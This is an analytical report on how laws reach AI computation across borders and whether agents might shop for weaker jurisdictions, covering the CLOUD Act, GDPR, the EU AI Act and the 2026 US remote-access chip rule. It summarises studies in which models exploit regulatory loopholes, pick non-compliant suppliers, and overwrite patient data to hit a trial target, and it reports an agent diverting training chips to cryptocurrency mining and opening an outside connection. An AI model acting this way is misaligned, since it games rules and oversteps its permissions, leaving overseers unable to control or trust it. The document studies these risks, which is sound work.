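On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers.

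Under the draft, a Chinese developer would be making a controlled export if it rented chips in Malaysia and loaded a restricted model onto them to give local customers faster answers. It would not be making one if it kept the model in Shanghai and the same customers used it over the internet, though they might notice no difference except the delay. American rules on remote access, discussed later, raise a similar problem for chips instead of models.

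The draft would not affect an agent that only calls a Chinese model, but it would affect software that decides where a Chinese developer hosts its own models. A scheduler that copied restricted weights to a cheaper region abroad could make an unlicensed export without anyone deciding to export them. This is an inference from the draft's scope, and the final rules may differ.

### How governments reach data centres abroad

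A government can claim authority over a data centre because the centre is on its territory or because one of its companies runs it. Both claims rest on principles of international law. The territorial principle allows a state to govern conduct on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

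Richardson and colleagues call companies that run data centres abroad "jurisdictional hooks" for their home governments. Of the projects outside the United States that reportedly had AI uses, American companies ran 27%, or 56% when weighted by investment. Among investments that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator, all were American in 26 countries and all were Chinese in eight. Public information on Chinese projects was scarce, so these figures probably understate the Chinese share.

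The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of jurisdiction through companies. It grew out of a dispute over an American warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply in Ireland and won in a federal appeals court in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under American jurisdiction must now comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

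If the Frankfurt lender moves from AWS's Virginia region to AWS's Frankfurt region, it may avoid a GDPR transfer, but its stored data remains within reach of an American order. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France acknowledged the same problem in June 2025, when he told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

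A provider can therefore face conflicting legal duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is not enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the provider may be able to rely on another ground for the transfer. If an American order meets neither condition, the provider breaks European law by handing over the data and American law by refusing. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask an American court to cancel or change an order in some of these conflicts, but only where the other country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. China's Data Security Law creates a similar conflict by forbidding organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

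The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data and gives the United States no general power over what foreign data centres compute. An order can require a provider to disclose prompts, files and logs it has kept, but a provider that deleted everything once the model had answered would have little to hand over. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a state can claim jurisdiction without having control, which depends on whether the state can enforce its claim and whether the company cooperates.

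When an agent switches between regions of one provider, the provider's nationality stays the same, but it can change when a router switches between providers, even if both have data centres in the same city. An operator worried about foreign access to its data therefore needs to restrict which providers can be used, as well as which regions.

### Avoidance by place alone

Yew and colleagues sort the ways a company might avoid the AI Act into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or qualify for a category with lighter duties. They compare the first approach to how seed producers responded when the EU regulated genetically modified crops. The producers used radiation and chemicals to make plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

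A company does not have to go abroad to use an exemption or get into a more lightly regulated category. To claim an exemption, it can describe commercial work as scientific research, or release a model under an open licence while withholding what others would need to use it. To get into a lighter category, it can market a product for schools as a general-purpose model, train a model to do badly on the tests that would mark it as a systemic risk, or keep its training below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for instance by distilling a large model into a smaller one. It can also describe a system's intended use so narrowly that a customer who uses it differently takes over the provider's duties.

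Some ways of staying outside the law's scope involve location. In one, a company runs its model outside the EU and gives the output to a person, also outside the EU, who makes a decision affecting people in the EU. The company then argues that only a human decision entered the EU. In another, a simple rule-based program replaces the person. AI models abroad label the speech, pictures and sound in a video, and the program, also abroad, merges the labels into one tag. European users search with the tag, and the company argues that they are not using the AI's output.

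In both cases, moving the machine achieves nothing without the extra step in between. Even with that step, the argument may fail, because the stated aim of Recital 22 is to prevent companies from circumventing the Act. Neither arrangement would help the Frankfurt lender, which the Act covers as a deployer in the EU whether or not the output formally crosses the border.

The Act's provision depends on where the deployer is, so a lender that moves its computations abroad but keeps its office in Frankfurt remains a deployer in the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might place servers or run computations outside the EU because the Act covers only deployers established there, but this would not avoid the Act. Their better example is moving training abroad to exploit the uncertainty over EU copyright law.

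Google argued in court that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply because its conduct had taken place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

Moving training to avoid copyright law is the only strategy in the taxonomy with a good chance of working by relocation alone. Whether it works depends on how courts treat Recital 106 and, in the UK, on Getty's appeal. Yew and colleagues present all the strategies as hypotheses because no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote.

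### What an agent's choice can alter

| Rule | Connecting factor | Effect of moving the job |
|---|---|---|
| UK copyright in training | Where the copying happens | Removes the UK duty; the new country's copyright law applies |
| UK copyright in imported models | Bringing an infringing copy into the UK | Training abroad is no defence by itself, but the High Court held that a model storing no copies does not infringe |
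| GDPR, general duties | Where the organisation is established, or whose data it handles | None for an EU company |
| GDPR, transfers | Personal data going to an organisation outside the European Economic Area | Creates a duty |
| Data localisation | Where the data originates and where companies keep it | Can cause a breach |
| EU AI Act | EU market, deployer in the EU, or output used there | None |
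| AI Act's copyright policy | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | None on the broad reading of Recital 106 |
| SB 53 | The developer and the scale of its training | None |
| RAISE Act | The developer and its model's link to New York | None while the model is deployed in New York |
| China's draft controls | A restricted model leaving China | Creates a licensing duty; remote access is outside the draft |
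| US CLOUD Act | Provider under American jurisdiction | None, unless the provider also changes |

The clearest way in the table to escape a law is to move training to a country with different copyright law, but most agents can't do this. An agent that sends requests to a hosted model has no influence over where the developer trained that model. An agent can affect which copyright law applies to training only if it starts the training job itself, as agents can with SkyPilot. For example, an agent fine-tuning a model on newspaper articles for a British publisher could copy the articles in London or in Tokyo, and different copyright law would apply in each place.

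Moving the computation is more likely to create a legal duty than to remove one for the Frankfurt lender's agent, which only runs a finished model. A global endpoint makes each request cheaper but does not remove the lender's duties under the AI Act and the GDPR. If the endpoint sends a request to a country for which the lender has no valid transfer basis, the lender breaks the GDPR and can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

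## Would an agent seek out weaker rules without being asked?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents prefer regions with weaker rules. An agent could end up in such a region by accident, without any motive, just by using a global endpoint. It is also plausible that an agent would seek one out if directed to, because language models can devise ways around tax law when asked. It is harder to judge whether an agent would learn to prefer weaker rules, because the evidence comes from simulated regulations, lawsuits and office tasks in which no agent had to choose where to compute.

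### How training could create the preference

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well. The reward often measures only whether the task succeeded, but a law can still influence what the agent learns by affecting how often tasks succeed.

Suppose a developer trains an agent to get computing jobs done and lets it choose between two providers. The careful provider checks who its customers are and turns some jobs away, while the lax one accepts everybody. In one round, the agent makes six attempts, three with each provider. All three attempts with the lax provider succeed, but only one with the careful provider does. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 4/6, or about 0.67.

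A common training method subtracts this average from each reward, so a success counts as +0.33 and a failure as −0.67. The adjusted rewards then total +1 for the lax provider and −1 for the careful one. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the lax provider, although the reward included nothing about identity checks. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any difference in success rates.

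With two providers, the average push towards the lax one is proportional to

*q × (1 − q) × (a − b)*

where *q* is the agent's current probability of choosing the lax provider, and *a* and *b* are the success rates with the lax and the careful provider. The push is zero if the agent never tries the lax provider, or if both providers complete jobs equally often. The learned route therefore requires a real choice of provider during training, and checks that cost the agent some successes. If the operator had completed the paperwork beforehand, the checks would cost the agent nothing and it would learn nothing from them.

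An agent could also do something similar within a single task, without any training. If one provider rejects a job, a persistent agent tries another, so it will tend to end up with one that asks fewer questions.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Liu and colleagues argue that regulations are open to the same behaviour because they set measurable thresholds and exceptions but only partly state their purpose. To test this, they built 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two used real regulations with known loopholes, such as the American rule on when company insiders may trade shares, without the amendments that later closed those loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes to invented worlds so that a model could not rely on familiar institutions.

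The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with public weights. It read the regulation and the scoring rules, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the plan to a hidden list of actions, simulated the consequences and counted the points. Plans that broke a listed constraint received no reward. The others received more the better they ranked within their group of six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. After each round the system turned successful exploits into new constraints, so the model had to find new ones. Each setting ran for ten rounds, for a total of 60 plans.

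Liu and colleagues measured exploitation by counting how many of the removed amendments were matched by at least one plan. A plan matched an amendment if it used the gap the amendment had closed. The trained model matched 61% of the amendments, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one. In a setting about airline fares, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It included booking a cheaper flight that stops at the traveller's real destination, taking only hand luggage, and skipping the last leg.

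Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the prompt set a high score as the goal, and the growing list of constraints contained clues about which exploits had already worked.

Training also explains only part of the 61% result. When the same model wrote 60 plans without this training or any feedback, they matched 54% of the amendments. In the invented worlds, the model scored 61% without the training and 52% with it. Much of the ability was therefore there from the start, which weakens the claim that the reward caused the behaviour. But it also means an agent built on an ordinary model might find such gaps without any special training.

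The evidence that the behaviour transfers is more worrying. A model trained only on the real regulations found more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the planted settings themselves, and the largest gap was over 15 percentage points. An agent might therefore learn to exploit gaps in billing rules, for example, and later do the same when choosing cloud regions. This is an extrapolation, because all the settings had the same format and a choice of region may be presented quite differently.

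The remedies mostly failed. Raising penalties as much as 20-fold delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found, perhaps because a plan that obeys the letter of the rules seldom triggers a penalty. The researchers also changed the training method in three of the settings. The most effective change, making the model's plans less random, reduced the share of matched amendments from 70% to 57%. Models often refused a direct request to find a loophole but almost never refused a request for a high score. Asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

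In five settings, training continued for 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes, and some later plans reused an old exploit, reworded to fit the new constraints. A regulator that blocks one named location at a time could face the same problem.

One of the tax settings concerns base erosion and profit shifting, the practice of moving profits to low-tax countries. The trained model matched 80% of that setting's amendments. The loophole types used for the planted settings also include financial firms routing operations through laxly regulated jurisdictions. But Liu and colleagues report no results by type of loophole, so the study does not show how readily a model exploits differences between countries.

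The models wrote plans but did not carry them out. Liu and colleagues trained four other models with public weights, and these matched 46% to 52% of the amendments. They did not test closed frontier models or agents that use tools. A language model judged the matches, though it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled cases. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real-world damage.

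### Lawsuits and tax havens

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which two agents chose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering a settlement. One type of agent was trained by reinforcement learning, one was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a prompt, one combined GPT-4o with a learned choice of tactic, and one followed handwritten rules. The agents found sequences of moves that were procedurally valid but wore the opponent down, for example repeated document requests with settlement offers in between.

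This is weak evidence that agents exploit rules unprompted, because the trained agent was rewarded for exploiting them. It earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit it added to its own burden. GPT-4o's prompt described it as an "adversarial litigation strategy assistant" and included a bankruptcy filing as an example of a good delaying move.

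The trained agent had the highest win rate (74%, counting settlements as half a win) but one of the lowest scores on Badhe's measure of exploitation, about 1. The prompted GPT-4o scored more than 10, and the handwritten rules scored more than 23. The trained agent therefore learned to win without the heaviest exploitation, even though its reward encouraged exploitation. The agents could also ask to move the case to another court, the simulation's closest equivalent to choosing a jurisdiction, but Badhe reports no separate result for that move.

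*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a program that does choose between countries. The program plans the structure of a multinational that owns a valuable patent and sells in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. It can also use Bermuda, but only as a tax haven. It tries out subsidiaries, licences and transfers of the patent, and calculates the profit left after tax and company set-up costs. The researchers compared only structures that earned revenue in all four markets, so large differences in profit came from the legal arrangement.

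The most profitable structures relied unusually often on two Dutch tax provisions concerning low-tax jurisdictions. A second program found that the profitable structures shared a pattern in which an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the other companies. This pattern is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

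The researchers gave the program only after-tax profit as a target, not that scheme. But they chose the countries and translated the relevant laws into code by hand, so the model already contained everything the scheme needed. The program is also a conventional search algorithm, and it uses language models only to translate users' descriptions into code.

Tax also differs from most of the laws that affect computing, because every dollar of tax lowers the program's score. A duty under copyright or privacy law affects an agent's reward only if it makes a job more expensive, slower or more likely to fail. The tax result is therefore most relevant to rules that burden the agent when it chooses where to compute, such as a fee or an identity check, and much less relevant to liabilities the operator faces months later.

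In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models could devise tax schemes when asked to. They collected 36 American schemes, nine of them international. For each, they gave two models from 2024 the legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and told them to come up with a strategy. A tax expert judged 18 of the 72 answers fully workable. One appeared to be new. It used an investment fund to give one taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of offsetting trades, while other investors took most of the gain. Current models would probably do better.

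The models were worse at noticing when a scheme fails. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work, and Claude Sonnet 4 still judged 20 of them potentially viable. An operator who asks an agent for a lightly regulated place to compute could therefore get confident but wrong advice.

### When a rule stands in the way of a target

An agent might break a rule outright instead of avoiding it through a loophole. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with a task that resembles choosing a compute provider. They put 12 models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant and told them to watch costs and delivery times. The prompt included an environmental regulation, but nobody told the models to look for a way around it. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while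 the cheapest one with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took seven.

When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When the prompt also mentioned a $2,400 fine and a low chance of an audit, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. The fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it saved money on average unless an audit was certain. Across every combination of wording and enforcement, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

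Ordinary placement software ignores fines, as in the earlier example with three regions. A language model that reads about weak enforcement can compare the fine with the saving, and some models then choose the saving. An operator who tells an agent that a region's regulator rarely inspects anyone might therefore make the agent less likely to obey the rules there.

Deadlines had an even larger effect. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, said enforcement was weak and added an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100% compliance. An agent that places computing jobs could face this kind of pressure whenever the permitted region is full.

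However, this test gave the models an unusually strong incentive to choose a noncompliant supplier. The compliant supplier was slower and cost 86% more than the cheapest one, whereas confining a hosted model adds a 10% premium. The price gaps between regions for spot machines are closer to the gap in the test. Okamoto and colleagues also tested a single purchase in a chat, and few of their models were among the strongest available.

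*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on longer tasks. In its 40 scenarios, an agent works with files and commands, and may miss a performance target if it works honestly. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model dismissed the other 25 patients' test results as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them so that the patients qualified.

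Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that only says how much depends on it. Neither tells the agent to break a rule, though some scenarios have weaknesses deliberately built into their checks. Violation rates ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke constraints in at least a quarter of their runs. Agents often broke constraints even when they were told only how much depended on the result, and Grok 4.20 did so in 56% of those runs.

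Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of these violations. When the researchers showed the models their own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any judged at least 82% of theirs unethical. The models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal that required almost the same work. If behaviour differs that much between two similar tasks, neither figure can predict what an agent will do when it chooses a region. Li, Fung and colleagues caution that the benchmark is a stress test and does not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave.

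### A case of diverted compute

In at least one documented case, an agent used compute for something nobody had asked it to do. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent model called ROME, reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the developers' training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but when they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent had started the activity. It had diverted chips meant for training to mining cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside machine that could weaken the developers' control. Its tasks required neither, and the violations recurred over several runs.

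The report describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning but does not show that mining increased the agent's reward, so it is unclear how the behaviour arose. The agent used chips it already had and did not rent more or choose a country, and nothing suggests it was looking for weaker rules. But the case shows that an agent in training can act outside the boundary its developers thought they had set. A restriction on regions is therefore safer if the provider enforces it than if it depends on the agent's cooperation.

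### Reasons an agent might not do it

An agent might follow the law when told to. Okamoto and colleagues' results support this for plain commands with no competing pressure, and Claude Opus 4.7's record suggests that some models also comply under pressure. But obedience prevents only evasion, not avoidance, because an agent that obeys every law can still choose a cheaper country with weaker rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a scenario in which someone gives an AI the world's financial information and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The predicted result is a stream of new loopholes, some beyond human understanding. The paper leaves open whether developers can make agents treat the law as binding in itself, and not just as a set of penalties to avoid.

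Operators can also remove the choice with the regional settings described earlier, which *HACO* (2026) and *Beyond Training* (2026) document across several platforms. In the formula above, a fixed region sets *q* to zero, so the agent has no preference to learn. This objection is strong for agents that only call a hosted model, but weaker for agents that launch their own jobs with credentials for several countries.

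Price may affect where an agent chooses to compute more than regulation does. Li and colleagues, who built the SkyNomad scheduler, simulated the same kind of job under different geographic limits. The job cost about $650 when the scheduler could use all 13 locations, $700 when it was limited to the United States, $870 when limited to Asia and $950 when limited to Europe. These gaps came from differences in machine prices and availability, not regulation.

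An agent that chose locations only by price could look like a jurisdiction shopper. The cheapest Asian location in that test was in Singapore, which also has permissive copyright law. If an agent trained a model there, an observer could not tell from that choice alone whether copyright law was a reason for it.

Regulation can still outweigh price if it affects whether a job runs. Suppose a job costs $1,000 with a lax provider and $1,100 with a careful one, and a refusal costs the operator $1,000 in lost time. If the careful provider refuses an extra 10% of jobs, those refusals cost an average of $100 per job, as much as the price difference. If it refused more than that, refusals would matter more to the agent than price. The objection is therefore strongest for duties that never interrupt a job, such as most copyright and privacy law, and weakest for checks that customers must pass before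 getting access.

### What carries over to the choice of region

None of these experiments let an agent choose between real cloud regions with different laws. *LegalSim* included a change of court, and the tax planner chose between countries, but neither involved choosing where to compute.

Some findings probably carry over to agents that choose where to compute. Models can find gaps in written rules when told only to get a high score, and some will choose a forbidden supplier if it is cheaper and enforcement looks weak. Both tendencies appeared in several models from different developers. So an agent with a free choice of provider, a strong incentive and a description of the rules would probably sometimes choose a place because its rules are weaker.

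These rates don't estimate how likely an agent is to engage in jurisdiction shopping. The 61% figure measures matches with old amendments, and the violation rates come from scenarios that researchers built to create conflict. The studies also gave the models the relevant rule in the prompt. An agent choosing a region usually sees a name, a price and perhaps a measure of availability, so it may know nothing about the law there unless it looks it up. It could still learn to prefer providers with fewer checks just by noticing which jobs succeed.

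An experiment on the learned route would have to vary the checks while keeping price, speed and reliability equal, train the agent on the outcomes, and then see which unfamiliar providers it chose. None of these studies measured the difference in success rates between providers with strict and lax checks (*a − b* in the formula), which would be the most useful number to have first. If legitimate customers' jobs succeed equally often with both, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the lax ones.

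## How do export controls treat computing power rented abroad?

Nobody has documented an agent choosing a country for its weaker rules, but Chinese companies have done something similar with AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy those chips could still rent them in a third country and use them over a network, which is known as remote access.

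### Why renting was not exporting

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, concluded in January 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A foreign customer could run a program on an American server without it counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

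The 2009 opinion predates the AI chip controls by more than a decade and fits them badly. The United States restricts these chips because of the computations they make possible, and a customer who rents a chip can run the same computations as one who buys it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls are meant to stop.

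Companies that rented chips abroad usually avoided export controls without breaking them, because the rules required a licence only when a chip changed hands. Shipping the same chips to China under a false customer name would have been evasion.

### Who rented, and how much

An early case involved iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American trade restrictions. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the company rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, but does not give the number of chips.

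Later deals were large. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, in servers that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought for about $100 million. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had secured much of the capacity of a site in Osaka with about 15,000 Blackwell chips. The Japanese company Datasection ran the site, and Tencent rented through an intermediary.

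The facts about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, are less certain. It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). It also reportedly made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips are suspected to have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Renting out chips in Singapore was generally lawful at the time, but sending them to China without a licence was not. The $12 billion figure doesn't show how much computing power Chinese customers rented.

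These deals are better evidence of jurisdiction shopping than a job that runs in a cheap region, because American law kept these companies from buying the chips for use at home. But they may not have chosen Indonesia or Japan for its laws, since any country with chips to rent and no objection to Chinese customers would have been suitable. In all of these cases, people rather than AI agents chose the location and negotiated the contracts, and somebody had to buy and install thousands of chips first.

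### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule still controls the movement of chips, but whether a chip needs a licence now depends partly on who will use it over the network. This approach lets BIS leave much of its 2009 position in place, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows that position without overturning it entirely. Some coverage inaccurately described the rule as making remote access an export, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

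The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. As BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if three things are true:

- The supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are for a certain data centre.
- That data centre will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power".
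- The company getting the access, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group includes China.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier can't escape having it by deliberately not asking. If a chip buyer's one large customer is a new Singaporean company with Chinese owners, the chip seller would be unwise to rely on that company's Singaporean address. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The next section discusses how well they can do this when the customer is an agent.

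A change in how chips are used can also trigger the licence requirement after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company bought chips lawfully in 2024 to serve local banks and rents them to a Chinese laboratory in 2027. The company then needs a licence if the laboratory's access exceeds the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

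Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks posts on a social network or products in an online shop, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security.

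The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which can change more easily than who owns them. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 chips for product recommendations and later use some of them to train a language model. The data centre's position under the exemption would then change without any new contract or delivery. An agent allowed to reassign idle chips could make that switch without anyone at the retailer considering the exemption.

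### Five more countries, and the end of an older rule

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual users are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips there without this licence, provided the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

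This exemption does not cover remote access by Chinese customers. An American provider can ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 to give a Chinese company access to them above the threshold.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Both measures address relocation, because a rule limited to the five listed countries would encourage data centres to open elsewhere.

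The same rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, and to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for destinations BIS considered safe. It would also have placed some limits on cloud access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The United States has therefore dropped its control on exporting model weights only weeks after China proposed to restrict some exports of models.

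### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A data centre provides a "significant volume" of computing power if the access exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a measure of chip power that BIS has used since its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

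1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them are enough. At that rate, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about seven times the threshold, and the whole Osaka site to about 45 times. If the newspaper reports are accurate and no exemption applies, both arrangements would now need a licence.

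An ordinary agent uses far less computing power than the threshold. The agent in SkyPilot's trial had 16 chips. If all were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. It would take 48 such agents, running at the same time for one Chinese company in one data centre, to exceed it. That is a lot of agents for most companies but not for an AI laboratory, so a data centre would have to add up the computing power used by all of a customer's agents.

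TPP measures how powerful the chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s for a week would be over the threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year would not. Yet the second company would get about 18 times as many chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for California's law, 700 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk, and about a tenth of California's 10²⁶. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but a company could still train a sizeable one without crossing the threshold.

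The wording does not make clear what counts as access. An agent that only sends requests to a hosted model rents no chips in the usual sense, but the data centre still computes for the agent's operator. "Indirect access" could include this, especially as BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. If it does, the provider would need a way to convert a customer's requests into TPP.

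### Splitting a job to stay below the threshold

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work, a practice known as structuring. The rule partly prevents this by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that supplied one Chinese customer with 400 H100s in each of two such data centres would exceed the threshold.

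Export controls are harder to apply when the computing power comes from separate providers. Suppose a Chinese company's agent rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the company has about 33 million in total. The providers have not linked their data centres, although the agent's scheduler treats them as one pool. Each provider also sees only its own share, so it may have no "knowledge" of the rest.

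Splitting work this way would be little use for a large training run, whose chips have to work as a single system, but small experiments and requests to a finished model are easy to split. An agent with many such jobs might end up structuring unintentionally, just by using available machines wherever it found them. No reported case involves an agent doing this.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each of a data centre's Chinese customers or to all of them together. BIS refers to access for "an entity" when it describes the control and for "companies" when it summarises the rule. Under the first reading, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, but under the second it could rent that many to only one. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. It also suggests that operators with several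 sites consider separating the computing they provide to affected customers from the rest.

### A duty that follows the customer

Renting computing power abroad used to require no licence, so a Chinese company could move a large job from one foreign data centre to another without one. Now the licence requirement applies to the company at every foreign data centre with controlled chips. The table shows how this works for H100s already in place, leaving aside the recommender exemption.

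| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys 1,000 chips for its own site in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| It rents 1,000 chips from a Malaysian company instead | No licence | Licence |
| It moves the rented job to Norway | No licence | Licence |
| It rents only 500 chips, at one site | No licence | No licence, if the site's other affected customers don't count towards the total |
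| A German company rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia | No licence | No licence |

In the earlier formula for choosing a place, the permitted set *P* now depends on who is asking. Two agents could send identical jobs to the same region at the same price, and the data centre could lawfully accept only one of them. If a Shanghai bank bought the Frankfurt lender, the machine, the job and the lender's office would stay the same, but the lender would have a Chinese ultimate parent, so its data centre would have to check how much computing power the lender was using. The lender's 16 chips would be fine, but 1,000 would be a problem.

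The United States can regulate the Malaysian company's rental, even though the data centre, its owner and the customer are all foreign, because the chips are American products or depend on American technology. This authority differs from the jurisdiction over territory and companies described earlier, and it still applies after the chips are resold. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies when somebody builds the chips into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

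The supplier or the data centre must get the licence, not the customer. An agent looking for chips would therefore encounter the rule when a provider refused its request, delayed it or asked for ownership details. The agent could learn to prefer lax providers as a result, but this should affect only agents of companies with a parent in an embargoed country, unless providers also turn away other customers out of caution.

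Location still matters because the rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It does not cover a chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia, so a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s there would probably remain outside section 744.24. This is an inference from the wording, and other restrictions could still apply, for example if the company is on an American blacklist. A Chinese company might therefore avoid the new licence requirement by moving a job from Malaysia to the United States.

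### Objections and replies

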